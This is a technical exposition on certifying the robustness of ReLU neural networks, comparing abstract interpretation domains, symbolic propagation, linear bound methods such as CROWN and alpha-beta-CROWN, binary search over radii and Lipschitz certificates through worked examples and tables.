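Yang and colleagues compare three domains on one small layer. Its inputs are the four points (1, 0), (0, 2), (1, 2) and (2, 1), and its outputs are $\max(0, x_1 + 2x_2)$ and $\max(0, x_1 - x_2 + 1)$. The true ranges of the outputs are 1 to 5 and 0 to 2.

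| Domain | What it stores | $\max(0, x_1 + 2x_2)$ | $\max(0, x_1 - x_2 + 1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals (box) | a lower and an upper limit per neuron | 0 to 6 | 0 to 3 |
| Zonotope | each neuron as a linear expression in shared noise variables | 1 to 5 | 0 to 3 |
| Polyhedra | any linear inequalities between neurons | 1 to 5 | 0 to 2 |

Intervals are the cheapest. For a neuron with weights $w_j$, bias $b$ and inputs between $l_j$ and $u_j$, the lower limit before the ReLU is

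$$\hat l = b + \sum_{w_j > 0} w_j l_j + \sum_{w_j < 0} w_j u_j ,$$

and exchanging $l_j$ and $u_j$ gives the upper limit. The ReLU then raises negative limits to zero. As in the first section's example, this ignores the dependence between neurons.

A zonotope keeps part of that dependence. It represents each neuron as a constant plus multiples of noise variables that range from −1 to 1, and two neurons that share a noise variable move together. It loses precision only at the ReLUs, because multiplying by weights and adding biases is exact. Polyhedra can describe much more, but combining the on and off cases of each ReLU into one shape takes exponential time and memory in the worst case. Singh, Laurel and colleagues (2025) explain in *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation* that the classical domains suit networks badly because networks have many non-linear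 steps and typically no loops. Researchers have therefore designed new domains for them.

### Symbolic propagation

In *Analyzing Deep Neural Networks with Symbolic Propagation*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2019) proposed a method that takes little computation and keeps dependences that intervals lose. The 2021 paper by Yang and colleagues develops it further. Both papers use a network with inputs $x$, between 4 and 6, and $y$, between 3 and 4. The hidden neurons are $p = \max(0, 2x + 3y)$ and $q = \max(0, x - y)$, and the output is $p - q$.

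With intervals, $p$ lies between 17 and 24 and $q$ between 0 and 3, so the output lies between 14 and 24. But an output of 14 would need $p = 17$, which requires $x = 4$, and also $q = 3$, which requires $x = 6$. Symbolic propagation avoids this contradiction. Neither neuron ever receives a negative value, so both ReLUs leave their inputs unchanged, and the output is

$$(2x + 3y) - (x - y) = x + 4y .$$

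Substituting the ranges of $x$ and $y$ now gives 16 to 22, which is exact.

In general the method treats a ReLU neuron according to its range before the ReLU:

- If the neuron is on throughout the region, it keeps its linear expression.
- If the neuron is off throughout the region, its expression is 0.
- If the neuron is unstable, meaning on for some inputs and off for others, a new variable $s$ takes its place. The method records only that $s$ lies between 0 and the neuron's upper limit.

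A narrower range may show that a neuron is stable. The neuron then keeps its expression, which narrows the ranges in later layers. Yang and colleagues measured this on an MNIST network with nine hidden layers and 1,800 neurons, for a region in which pixels with a brightness of at least 0.9 could become brighter. For one image, they proved 469 neurons stable using intervals alone and 1,773 using intervals with symbols.

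According to the 2021 version of the papers' theorem, intervals with symbolic propagation are at least as precise as zonotopes without it, provided the network is fully connected and the input region is a box. Under the same conditions, adding symbols to zonotopes gives the same result as adding them to intervals. The proof compares the methods neuron by neuron. The symbolic method loses no precision at a stable neuron. At an unstable neuron, both methods replace the output with an interval from 0 to the neuron's upper limit, and the symbolic method's upper limit is never larger.

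This last step depends on which zonotopes the theorem covers. The 2021 paper specifies the version in Apron, a standard software library. That version discards the relation between an unstable neuron's input and its output. The theorem does not cover DeepZ, a zonotope domain that was built for neural networks and keeps part of that relation.

The result also fails for max pooling, a step in many image networks that passes on the largest of several values. Yang and colleagues take $x_1 = 2 + e_1 + e_2$ and $x_2 = 2 + e_1 - e_2$, with both noise variables between −1 and 1. The larger of $x_1$ and $x_2$ lies between 1 and 4. Zonotopes with symbols find this range, but intervals with symbols give 0 to 4, because neither value is always larger and the method then uses their separate limits.

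The measurements agree with the theorem. The table's percentages are relative to the average width of the output ranges that intervals alone produce, so a smaller figure means tighter bounds.

| Network | Apron zonotopes | Intervals with symbols | Apron zonotopes with symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 layers of 20 neurons | 28.2% | 9.7% | 9.7% |
| 9 layers of 200 neurons | 41.8% | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| Convolutional, with max pooling | 24.2% | 21.8% | 7.6% |

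An older way to gain precision is to track up to 32 shapes at once instead of one. On the smallest of these networks, this reduced the width for zonotopes from 28.2 to 20.7 percent, still twice the width from the symbolic method, and used about 32 times as much time and memory.

Symbols help much less once neurons are unstable. If $y$ in the small network lies between 4.5 and 5 instead, $x - y$ runs from −1 to 1.5 and $q$ becomes unstable. The output is then $2x + 3y - s$, with $s$ between 0 and 1.5, which gives a range of 20 to 27. Plain intervals give the same range, but the true range is 21.5 to 26.

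### Two lines around an unstable neuron

Bound propagation keeps a link between an unstable neuron and its input by enclosing the ReLU between two straight lines. If the neuron's input $z$ lies between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, then

$$a\,z \;\le\; \max(0, z) \;\le\; \frac{u}{u - l}\,(z - l), \qquad 0 \le a \le 1 .$$

The upper line joins the ReLU's values at the two ends of the range, which makes it the tightest linear upper bound. Any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound.

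For the unstable neuron $q$, $l = -1$ and $u = 1.5$, so the upper line is $0.6(x - y + 1)$. The output is therefore at least

$$2x + 3y - 0.6(x - y + 1) = 1.4x + 3.6y - 0.6 \ge 21.2 .$$

The lower line bounds the output above by $(2 - a)x + (3 + a)y$, whose largest value in the region is $27 - a$. A slope of $a = 0$ gives 27, which is no improvement, and a slope of $a = 1$ gives 26, the true maximum.

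Fast-Lin, the linear-bound algorithm of Weng and colleagues, makes the lower line parallel to the upper one. On this network, both lines have a slope of 0.6, and the resulting range is 21.2 to 26.4. DeepZ's zonotopes use the same parallel lines and give the same range, so they are more precise here than intervals with symbols. The theorem's ordering therefore depends on the choice of zonotope.

Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, introduced CROWN, which chooses the lower slope separately for each neuron. The area between the lower line and the ReLU is

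$$\tfrac12 a\,l^2 + \tfrac12 (1 - a)\,u^2 ,$$

which is smallest at $a = 1$ if $u \ge |l|$ and at $a = 0$ otherwise. For $q$ the rule picks 1, and the range becomes 21.2 to 26. On a four-layer MNIST network with 1,024 neurons per layer, this freedom raised the average L-infinity radius from Fast-Lin's 0.00823 to 0.00997, or by 21 percent. On a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network the gain was 26 percent. CROWN also handles smooth activation functions such as tanh, for which it uses tangents and chords of the curve.

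DeepPoly, an abstract domain designed for neural networks, works in much the same way. It stores a numerical range for every neuron, along with linear lower and upper bounds written in terms of earlier neurons. For box regions, Yang and colleagues rank it as more precise than both kinds of zonotope they tested and less precise than polyhedra.

### Substituting back to the input

To bound a margin, the verifier works backwards from the output:

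1. It writes the margin as a linear function of the last hidden layer.
2. It replaces each unstable neuron with one of its lines, taking the lower line if the neuron's coefficient is positive and the upper line if it is negative. Stable neurons need no approximation.
3. It inserts the weights and biases of that layer, which turns the expression into a linear function of the layer before.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until only the network's inputs remain.

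The result is a linear function that never exceeds the margin anywhere in the region, $g(x) \ge w^\top x + c$. As in the previous section, the worst change within the box costs $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights, so the smallest value is

$$\min_{\lVert x - x_0 \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} \left(w^\top x + c\right) = w^\top x_0 + c - \varepsilon \lVert w \rVert_1 .$$

If this number is positive for every rival class, the box is safe. Linear bounds also work for Euclidean balls, with the Euclidean norm of $w$ replacing the L1 norm.

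On the first section's network, the lines prove a larger radius than intervals or symbolic propagation. At the input (2, 1), the robust radius is 1.25, and intervals prove 0.83. The neuron $h_2 = \max(0, x_1 - x_2)$ becomes unstable once $\varepsilon$ exceeds 0.5. Symbolic propagation then replaces it with a new variable and also proves only 0.83. With an upper line for $h_2$, the margin is at least $5.5 - 5\varepsilon$, which proves any radius below 1.1. The gain depends on bounding the margin as a single function. A verifier that computed the lowest score of the predicted class and the highest score of the rival separately would prove only 0.83, even with the same lines.

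The lines require $l$ and $u$ for every neuron. The verifier computes these layer by layer, treating each neuron as if it were the output and substituting back to the input. For $m$ layers of $n$ neurons, this takes on the order of $m^2n^3$ time. *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods* describes a scheme in which the user chooses how many layers to substitute through at each stage. Substituting through none gives the interval limits. Substituting back to the input for every layer gives Fast-Lin or CROWN, and doing so only for the output gives CROWN-IBP, a hybrid that needs less computation. The scheme always keeps the tighter of the linear and interval limits, because the linear ones can be looser. For example, a lower line with slope 1 falls below zero for negative inputs, although a ReLU's output is never negative.

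These calculations can now be run on very large networks. In *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks*, Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) ran DeepPoly on ResNet50, an image classifier with 2.94 million neurons, and on VGG-16, which has 13.6 million. None of the existing DeepPoly implementations they tested could finish either network, and the largest network any of them completed had about 968,000 neurons. Their system, Scepter, computes in advance everything that depends only on the network's architecture and generates a program that it can reuse for other regions. This suits a search over radii, which analyses the same network repeatedly.

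### From linear bounds to complete verifiers

Better lines can tighten the bounds only to a limited extent, because each pair encloses one neuron without regard to the others. *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods* cites earlier experiments in which even the best possible relaxation of this kind left much of the gap to the exact answer. The leading complete verifier, α,β-CROWN, starts from linear bounds and adds several improvements.

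The α in α-CROWN stands for the slopes of the linear lower bounds on the neurons. CROWN's area rule sets each slope from its neuron alone, without accounting for how the margin depends on that neuron. α-CROWN instead adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent to raise the lower bound on the margin. Any slope between 0 and 1 is valid, so the result is sound even if the ascent stops early.

Closing the remaining gap requires branch-and-bound. The verifier picks an unstable neuron and splits the problem into one case with $z \ge 0$ and another with $z \le 0$. The neuron is linear in each case, so it needs no bounding lines. Splitting on $h_2$ in the first section's network gives a margin of at least $5 - 4\varepsilon$ when $z \ge 0$ and $6 - 4\varepsilon$ when $z \le 0$. Both are positive for every radius below 1.25, so a single split recovers the full robust radius.

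The β refers to how the verifier uses the condition that defines a case. For $z \ge 0$, it subtracts $\beta z$ from the linear bound, with $\beta \ge 0$. This can only lower the expression where the condition holds, so the minimum over the whole box is still a valid bound for the case. Where the condition fails, the subtraction raises the expression, and a good choice of β can prevent those points from determining the minimum. If a case remains unproved, the verifier splits another neuron. Once it has split them all, the network is linear in every case and exact answers are possible, but there may be $2^n$ cases. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list two further components, cutting planes (extra linear constraints that tighten the bounds) and a mixed-integer solver for smaller networks.

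α,β-CROWN ranked first among the 13 tools in that competition, ahead of Vibecheck and PyRAT. A correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one cost 150, while a tool that ran out of time simply scored nothing. Even the best tool leaves many problems open. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) reports that α,β-CROWN solved all 18 problems on VGG-16, but only 62.5 percent of those on vision transformers, a newer type of image network.

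It also solved 77.7 percent of ReluSplitter, a benchmark whose networks were rewritten to make stable neurons unstable without changing the function. The robust radius stays the same, but proving it becomes harder. Like products of layer norms, region-by-region bounds depend on both the function and how the weights express it.

### The search

In the small example, the bound $5.5 - 5\varepsilon$ could be solved for the radius directly. Larger networks offer no such formula. As Zhang and colleagues explain, the lines depend on $l$ and $u$, which themselves change with $\varepsilon$, so the final bound is a complicated function of the radius. It is easy to compute for any one value of $\varepsilon$, however, and that is all a binary search needs:

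1. Set $\text{low} = 0$ and $\text{high} = 0.5$.
2. Let $\text{mid} = (\text{low} + \text{high})/2$ and run the verifier on the box of radius mid.
3. If it proves the box safe, set low to mid. Otherwise set high to mid.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until $\text{high} - \text{low} \le 0.001$, then return low.

Each call halves the range, so after $k$ calls its width is $0.5/2^k$. The width is 0.00195 after eight calls and 0.00098 after nine, so narrowing it below 0.001 takes nine calls. Suppose a verifier can prove every radius up to 0.037. It fails at 0.25, 0.125 and 0.0625, succeeds at 0.03125, and fails at 0.0469 and 0.0391. It then succeeds at 0.0352, fails at 0.0371 and succeeds at 0.0361, which the search returns.

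The tolerance must be small compared with the radii. On the seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, CROWN's average radius was 0.00169. If that were the largest provable radius for some image, the nine-call search would return 0.00098, which is 42 percent too low. Seven more calls would reduce the tolerance to less than 0.00001. If an attack has found an adversarial example, the search can start with high set to that example's distance, which can save calls.

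### Why the last accepted radius is sound

A verifier can reject a box and accept a larger one with the same centre, even though every smaller box inside a safe box is also safe. For example, a network with a skip connection (one that carries values past a layer) can compute the margin $0.5 + \max(0, z) - 0.9z$, which is never below 0.5. If $z$ ranges from −1 to 0.9 at some radius, CROWN's rule sets the lower slope to 0. The lower bound on the margin is then $0.5 - 0.9 \times 0.9 = -0.31$, so the verifier rejects the box. At a larger radius, $z$ might range from −1.1 to 1.2. The rule then sets the slope to 1, the bound becomes $0.5 - 0.1 \times 1.1 = 0.39$, and the verifier accepts the box.

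A binary search that tried the smaller radius first would move down and never test the larger one. It would return a smaller radius than the verifier could have proved, but that radius would still be safe, because the search sets low to a radius only after a complete proof for the box of that radius. Each proof is independent of the other verdicts, and rejections affect only which radius the search tries next. A user can therefore stop the search at any point and keep the current value of low.

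If the verifier is incomplete, the robust radius may well be larger than *high*. When a complete verifier rejects a radius, it supplies an adversarial example, so *high* is a true upper limit. If every call to a complete verifier finishes, *low* and *high* enclose the robust radius to within the tolerance.

### What a time limit does

If a complete verifier runs out of time, it has neither a proof nor an adversarial example, so the search has to treat the radius as rejected and try a smaller one. The result remains sound, but `high` is no longer an upper limit on the robust radius, and the radius the search returns depends on the time limit and the computer as well as the method.

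Yang and colleagues give running times that show how large the effect can be. They ran Reluplex on an aircraft collision-avoidance network, first alone and then with neuron ranges from symbolic propagation, which spare it the case splits for stable neurons. At one input, Reluplex proved all five radii they tried:

| Radius | Reluplex alone | Reluplex with symbolic ranges |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 11 s | under 1 s |
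| 0.025 | 49 s | 40 s |
| 0.05 | 319 s | 75 s |
| 0.075 | 1,559 s | 156 s |
| 0.1 | 6,513 s | 141 s |

With a limit of ten minutes per call, Reluplex alone would have proved none of these radii above 0.05, but with the ranges it would have proved 0.1. Across 25 calls on five inputs, the ranges cut the total time from 9.16 hours to 1.41 hours, although a few calls became slower.

Time limits still affect how much current tools can prove. Ladner and colleagues report tests of α,β-CROWN on six image classifiers trained to be verifiable, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per query. Of 60,000 queries, 2,994 timed out. The timeout rate was highest, at 14.33 percent, for a wide CIFAR-10 network at a radius of 2/255. The verifier certified 60.28 percent of the images in that test, but the true figure would be 74.61 percent if every unfinished query was for a safe, correctly classified image.

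An early timeout lowers the result of a binary search the most. If the first call, at 0.25, runs out of time, the search cannot return more than 0.25, however robust the network is. A user who suspects this can test the rejected radii again with a longer time limit, and any new proof raises the result.

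## Why bounds for one region usually prove a larger radius

A network with two inputs and three hidden neurons is small enough to run the main methods of the last two sections by hand. Let its margin be

$$g(x) = 1 + \max(0, x_1 + x_2 + 1) - \max(0, x_1 - x_2 + 1) - 3\max(0, x_1 - 2),$$

and call the three neurons $h_1$, $h_2$ and $h_3$, in that order. The predicted class has the score $1 + h_1$ and its only rival has the score $h_2 + 3h_3$.

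At the input (0, 0) the neurons have the values 1, 1 and 0, and the margin is 1. If neither input changes by more than 0.5, $h_1$ and $h_2$ stay on and $h_3$ stays off, so

$$g(x) = 1 + (x_1 + x_2 + 1) - (x_1 - x_2 + 1) = 1 + 2x_2 .$$

This reaches zero at $x_2 = -0.5$, so the robust radius is exactly 0.5.

### Six radii for one input

The exact Lipschitz constants depend on the steepest slope anywhere. The third neuron is on only where $x_1$ exceeds 2. With all three neurons on, the gradient is (−3, 2). With $h_1$ off and the other two on, as at the point (3, −5), it is (−4, 1). In both gradients, the absolute values of the entries add up to 5, and no other combination that occurs gives more than 3. The exact global L-infinity constant is therefore 5, which proves a radius of 0.2. The largest Euclidean length is that of (−4, 1), which is $\sqrt{17}$, or about 4.12. Dividing the margin by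 this length and then by $\sqrt 2$, because there are two inputs, gives a radius of 0.171.

The norm products start from the weight matrices

$$W_1 = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad W_2 = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & -1 & -3 \end{bmatrix}.$$

The largest row sums of absolute values in the two weight matrices are 2 and 5, so the L-infinity product is 10 and the radius is 0.1. The largest singular values are $\sqrt 3$ and $\sqrt{11}$. Their product is 5.74, which gives a radius of 0.123 after conversion to the L-infinity norm.

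Interval arithmetic gives $h_1$ a lower bound of $1 - 2\varepsilon$ and $h_2$ an upper bound of $1 + 2\varepsilon$, so the margin is at least $1 - 4\varepsilon$, which is positive for $\varepsilon$ below 0.25. Symbolic propagation shows that no neuron changes state up to a radius of 0.5, so it can write the margin as $1 + 2x_2$ and prove the full radius of 0.5.

| Method | Lower bound on the margin | Radius |
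|---|---|---|
| Product of L-infinity layer norms | $1 - 10\varepsilon$ | 0.100 |
| Product of Euclidean layer norms, converted | $1 - 8.12\varepsilon$ | 0.123 |
| Exact global Euclidean constant, converted | $1 - 5.83\varepsilon$ | 0.171 |
| Exact global L-infinity constant | $1 - 5\varepsilon$ | 0.200 |
| Intervals | $1 - 4\varepsilon$ | 0.250 |
| Symbolic propagation | $1 - 2\varepsilon$ | 0.500 |

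Even the crudest region method proves a larger radius here than the best possible global constant. The Euclidean product also proves a larger radius than the L-infinity product, despite the conversion. Both products are sound, so a user can compute both and keep the larger radius.

### Where a Lipschitz certificate loses radius

If the input moves from $x_0$ by a change $\delta$, the new margin is the old one plus everything it gains or loses along the way:

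$$g(x_0 + \delta) = g(x_0) + \int_0^1 \nabla g(x_0 + t\delta) \cdot \delta \; dt .$$

A Lipschitz certificate replaces the integral with $-L\varepsilon$. This is exact only if the steepest slope in the input space applies at every point of the path and the change runs against it in every coordinate. Leino describes this loss in two steps. The global constant is a conservative estimate of the local one, which is itself a conservative estimate of how far the output can move nearby. Using a computed bound on $L$ adds further losses. We can distinguish most of these losses in the example.

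**A steep slope far from the input.** The gradient is (0, 2) everywhere within 0.5 of the origin, so dividing the margin by 2 would give the full radius. The constant of 5 comes from points where $x_1$ exceeds 2, at least four times the robust radius away. Near the origin, $h_3$ contributes nothing. If its weight were −30 instead of −3, the exact constant would rise to 32 and the certified radius would fall to 0.031, but the robust radius and both region methods' radii would not change. A local constant avoids this loss but must be recalculated for each region.

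When $x_1$ rises by one, $h_1$ and $h_2$ both rise by one. They enter the margin with opposite signs, so near the origin the two changes cancel and $x_1$ has no effect on the margin. Norms use only absolute values, so they don't account for this cancellation. If we multiply each neuron's row sum by the absolute value of its output weight and add the results, we get $2 + 2 + 3 = 7$. The exact constant is 5 because of the cancellation. The L-infinity product is looser still, at 10, because it uses the largest row sum, 2, for every neuron, even though $h_3$ has a row sum of 1.

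Intervals have the same problem, so they prove only half of the robust radius here. Symbolic propagation keeps the signs and proves the full radius.

**Conversion between norms.** In the example, using the converted Euclidean constant instead of the L-infinity constant shrinks the radius by 14 percent. If the steepest gradient had only one nonzero component, the radius would shrink by the full factor of $\sqrt 2$.

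Recent tools still incur this loss. *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) uses norm relations to derive L-infinity certificates from Euclidean Lipschitz constants, because its methods are designed to estimate Euclidean constants and direct certificates would need L-infinity ones. Bound propagation is better suited to L-infinity changes than to Euclidean ones. According to *SDP-CROWN* (2025), the linear bounds used in bound propagation are tight for L-infinity changes because of an optimality property, but enclosing a Euclidean ball in a box can effectively enlarge the radius by $\sqrt n$. So part of the region methods' advantage in this comparison comes from the choice of norm.

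A single Lipschitz constant for the whole score vector covers all pairs of classes, but even an exact one can prove a smaller radius than a crude bound on the margin. In this example, the score vector's exact Euclidean constant is 4.19, which gives an L-infinity radius of 0.119. The margin's own Euclidean constant gives 0.171, and its norm product, a cruder bound, gives 0.123.

More classes can make this much worse. Suppose a third class trails by 20 and its margin has an L-infinity constant of 20. That margin alone allows a radius of 1, so the certificate stays at 0.2 if each pair has its own constant. But a single constant for all pairs must be at least 20, and dividing the smallest margin, 1, by it gives at most 0.05. Region methods that bound each margin separately avoid this loss.

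**The worst slope along the whole path.** Now let only $x_1$ change, with $x_2$ fixed at zero. As $x_1$ rises from 0 to 2, the margin stays at 1. It then falls by 3 per unit and reaches zero at $x_1 = 2.33$. This time the steep part lies on the way to the decision boundary, but it covers only the last seventh of the distance. The global constant along this line is 3, and the certificate subtracts $3\varepsilon$ from the margin starting at $x_1 = 0$, so it proves a radius of only 0.33. Symbolic propagation proves a radius of 1. Beyond that, $h_1$ and $h_2$ become unstable and its bounds no longer capture how they cancel.

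### What can be proved about the order

Symbolic propagation found the exact radius in the first example because no neuron was unstable in the ball. More generally, the method is exact on a box of radius $\varepsilon$ if every neuron of the ReLU network is either on throughout the box or off throughout it. The values entering the first layer's ReLUs are linear in the network's inputs, so the method computes their ranges exactly and determines which neurons are on and which are off. It keeps the exact expression for each neuron that is on and writes 0 for each that is off. The values entering the next layer's ReLUs are then also exact linear expressions in the inputs, and the same step applies again. At the output, the method has an exact linear expression for the margin throughout the box, so it computes the true smallest margin and accepts the box whenever it is safe.

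Let $\rho$ be the largest radius at which every neuron is still stable, $r^*$ the robust radius and $r_{\text{sym}}$ the largest radius that symbolic propagation can prove. Then

$$r_{\text{sym}} \ge \min(r^*, \rho).$$

Symbolic propagation finds the decision boundary exactly if the boundary comes before $\rho$, the radius at which the first neuron becomes unstable. Otherwise it proves at least $\rho$. Since a sound Lipschitz certificate never exceeds $r^*$, it can prove a larger radius than symbolic propagation only if that radius is beyond $\rho$. The same limit applies against Fast-Lin and CROWN, which use bounding lines only for unstable neurons. It does not apply against intervals, which proved 0.25 in the example although every neuron was stable up to 0.5.

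Intervals do have a guarantee of their own: they never prove a smaller radius than the product of the layers' L-infinity norms, provided both methods bound the margin directly. Suppose a layer's intervals extend at most $d$ to either side of the values at $x_0$. After multiplication by the next weight matrix $W$, they extend at most $\lVert W\rVert_\infty d$, and a ReLU does not widen them. At the output, the lower limit is at least the margin minus $\varepsilon$ times the product of the norms, which is the bound the certificate uses. Symbolic propagation is never looser than intervals, because the range of a sum always lies within the sum of the ranges. This gives a fixed order for every ReLU network and every input:

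$$\text{L-infinity norm product} \;\le\; \text{intervals} \;\le\; \text{symbolic propagation} \;\le\; \text{robust radius}.$$

Better Lipschitz constants, including exact ones, have no fixed place between the two ends of this chain.

Unstable neurons make linear bounds less accurate, by an amount that depends on the neurons' input limits and coefficients. For the parallel lines of Fast-Lin, the vertical gap between the lines is $u\lvert l\rvert/(u - l)$, where $l$ and $u$ are again the limits of the neuron's input. *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods* proves that the lower bound misses the true minimum by at most the sum of these gaps, each multiplied by the absolute value of the neuron's coefficient in the substituted expression. In the previous section's network, the unstable neuron $q$ had limits of −1 and 1.5 and a coefficient of −1, so the error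 could be at most 0.6, and it was actually 0.3. A neuron that is only just unstable adds little error, since the gap for limits of −0.01 and 1 is less than 0.01.

In a deep network the coefficients can matter more than the gaps. The same paper considers networks without biases in which every layer has $d$ neurons and every weight equals $1/d^p$. If $p$ is above 1, the error of the linear bounds vanishes as layers are added. If $p$ is below 1 and the radius is larger than $1/\sqrt d$, the expected error at random inputs grows without limit. Each layer has L-infinity norm $d^{1-p}$, which is below 1 in the first case and above 1 in the second. So in this family, layer norms above 1 make the product of norms grow with depth, and at those radii they also make the error of the linear bounds grow.

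### Three reversals

Removing the third neuron from the first example leaves

$$g(x) = 1 + \max(0, x_1 + x_2 + 1) - \max(0, x_1 - x_2 + 1).$$

At the origin the robust radius is still 0.5. The steep region is gone, and the absolute slopes now add up to at most 2. The exact global constant therefore proves the full 0.5, while intervals still prove 0.25. The product of the layers' Euclidean norms, one of the Lipschitz certificates that take the least compute, also beats intervals. Both weight matrices have a largest singular value of $\sqrt 2$, so the product is 2, which converts to an L-infinity radius of 0.354.

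Symbolic propagation only ties with the exact constant here, as it must, because no neuron is unstable within 0.5. A larger margin changes that. If the constant term is 2 instead of 1, the robust radius doubles to 1. The Lipschitz constant stays at 2 and proves all of it. Beyond a radius of 0.5, however, both neurons are unstable. Symbolic propagation then replaces them with separate variables and can guarantee only

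$$g(x) \ge 2 + 0 - (1 + 2\varepsilon) = 1 - 2\varepsilon ,$$

which is negative, so its radius is 0.5.

Fast-Lin does better. Both neurons have inputs between $1 - 2\varepsilon$ and $1 + 2\varepsilon$, so their lines have slope $k = (1 + 2\varepsilon)/(4\varepsilon)$, and the margin is at least $2 - k(4\varepsilon - 1)$, which is positive for $\varepsilon$ up to 0.89. No other slope for the lower line improves on this, so α-CROWN would prove the same radius. Here a single reusable number proves a larger radius than the best pair of lines around each neuron. A region method has to split the neurons into cases to recover the full radius.

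The third reversal needs just one input. Take

$$g(x) = 1 + \max(0, x) - \max(0, -x)$$

at $x = 0$. The two terms combine to $x$, so the margin is simply $1 + x$, the exact constant is 1 and the radius is 1. Both neurons are unstable at every radius above zero, with limits of $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. Fast-Lin uses lines of slope one half:

$$g(x) \ge 1 + \frac{x}{2} - \frac{-x + \varepsilon}{2} = 1 + x - \frac{\varepsilon}{2} \ge 1 - \frac{3\varepsilon}{2},$$

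which gives a radius of 2/3.

This example also changes the usual order among the region methods. Intervals bound the first neuron below by 0 and the second above by $\varepsilon$, which proves the full radius of 1. CROWN's area rule gives a tie between lower slopes of 0 and 1, because the range extends equally far on both sides of zero. CROWN proves a radius of only 0.5 with a slope of 1, but the full radius of 1 with a slope of 0. A tool that optimises the slope, or also computes the interval bound and keeps the better result, still proves a radius of 1.

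| Constant term and network | Robust radius | Exact L-infinity constant | L-infinity norm product | Intervals | Symbolic | Fast-Lin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, all three neurons | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1, without $h_3$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2, without $h_3$ | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.89 |
| 1, one input | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |

More computation can produce a looser region bound. *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods* proves that for some networks, substituting linear bounds all the way back to the input gives an arbitrarily looser bound than stopping at a later layer and using that layer's intervals.

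### What "usually" depends on

No theorem guarantees that region methods prove a larger radius than every Lipschitz certificate, but they usually do on the networks and inputs found in practice. They are more likely to do so when few neurons are unstable within the ball and when the Lipschitz bound is well above the network's slopes near the input.

The number of unstable neurons depends heavily on the size of the region. The previous section's figure of 1,773 stable neurons out of 1,800 was for the smallest region that Yang and colleagues tried, in which only pixels with a brightness of at least 0.9 could become brighter. With a threshold of 0.4, symbolic propagation proved only 263 neurons stable for the same image. In a network with three layers of 20 neurons, the count fell less, from 59 to 44 out of 60.

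Some neurons that a method treats as unstable are actually stable. On a network with 1,200 neurons, symbolic propagation proved 250 of them stable in the larger region, while Planet, an older verifier that computes neuron ranges with linear programs, proved 772. Imprecision at early neurons widens the computed ranges of later ones, which then seem unstable as well. The exactness argument is therefore most useful for small radii, which are often the radii of interest. Even there, a few unstable neurons can loosen the bounds, and Weng and colleagues found trained networks on which their local Lipschitz bound beat their linear bounds for L1 changes.

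The reversals above also depend on knowing a tight Lipschitz constant. In the one-input example, exactly one neuron is on at any point other than zero, so the slope is 1. LipSDP, LiPopt and GeoLIP let the two neurons' slopes vary independently, so none of them can return a constant below 2. The certified radius is then at most 0.5, and Fast-Lin again proves a larger one. In the two-input network without $h_3$, independent slopes also give a constant of 2, but there it is the exact value.

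We could find the exact constants by hand because three neurons with two inputs divide the plane into only seven regions, but a layer of 1,024 neurons with 784 inputs can produce close to $2^{1024}$ regions. Computing the constants exactly is NP-hard even with a single hidden layer, and recent results rule out several possible workarounds.

One approach is to restrict the network's form. *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify* (Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana, 2026) considers networks with one hidden layer, no biases and output weights all equal to 1. The output of such a network is convex, so its minimum is easy to find. But deciding whether its Euclidean Lipschitz constant reaches a given threshold is NP-complete, even if the first layer has sparse whole-number weights. The L-infinity constant is somewhat easier to compute for convex networks. Froese and colleagues show that, for a fixed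 number of inputs, the computation time grows only polynomially with the size of the network, with an exponent that does not depend on the number of inputs. The time may still grow too quickly with the number of inputs to be practical for images. Classification also requires the Lipschitz constant of a margin, which is the difference between two scores and is generally not convex even when both scores are.

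Reducing the number of inputs does not make a deep network's Lipschitz constant easy to approximate. *APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs* (2026) proves that, even with a single input, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an approximation ratio below 22/21 unless P = NP. A deep network can fold one input interval repeatedly, so its number of linear pieces can grow exponentially with depth. In practice, region methods for large networks are therefore compared with an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant that may be far too high.

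## What the measured L-infinity radii show

For trained networks, the most direct comparison comes from Yang and colleagues, whose tool PRODeep includes both a Lipschitz method and symbolic propagation. They ran both methods on the same MNIST classifiers and images. For the Lipschitz radius, they computed one LipSDP constant for a network's whole score vector and converted it to the L-infinity norm. For the symbolic radius, they used binary search to find the largest box that symbolic propagation could prove safe.

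| Network | Input | Lipschitz radius | Symbolic radius | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hidden layers of 20 neurons, constant 23.928 | 1 | 0.020 | 0.037 | 1.9 |
| | 2 | 0.016 | 0.018 | 1.1 |
| | 3 | 0.018 | 0.031 | 1.7 |
| 9 hidden layers of 200 neurons, constant 240.987 | 1 | 0.0024 | 0.007 | 2.9 |
| | 2 | 0.0016 | 0.004 | 2.5 |
| | 3 | 0.0024 | 0.008 | 3.3 |

Symbolic propagation proves a larger radius than the Lipschitz certificate in all six cases, and by a larger factor on the deeper network. The deeper network's Lipschitz constant is ten times the shallow network's, and its Lipschitz radii are 7.5 to 10 times smaller. Its symbolic radii are only 3.9 to 5.3 times smaller.

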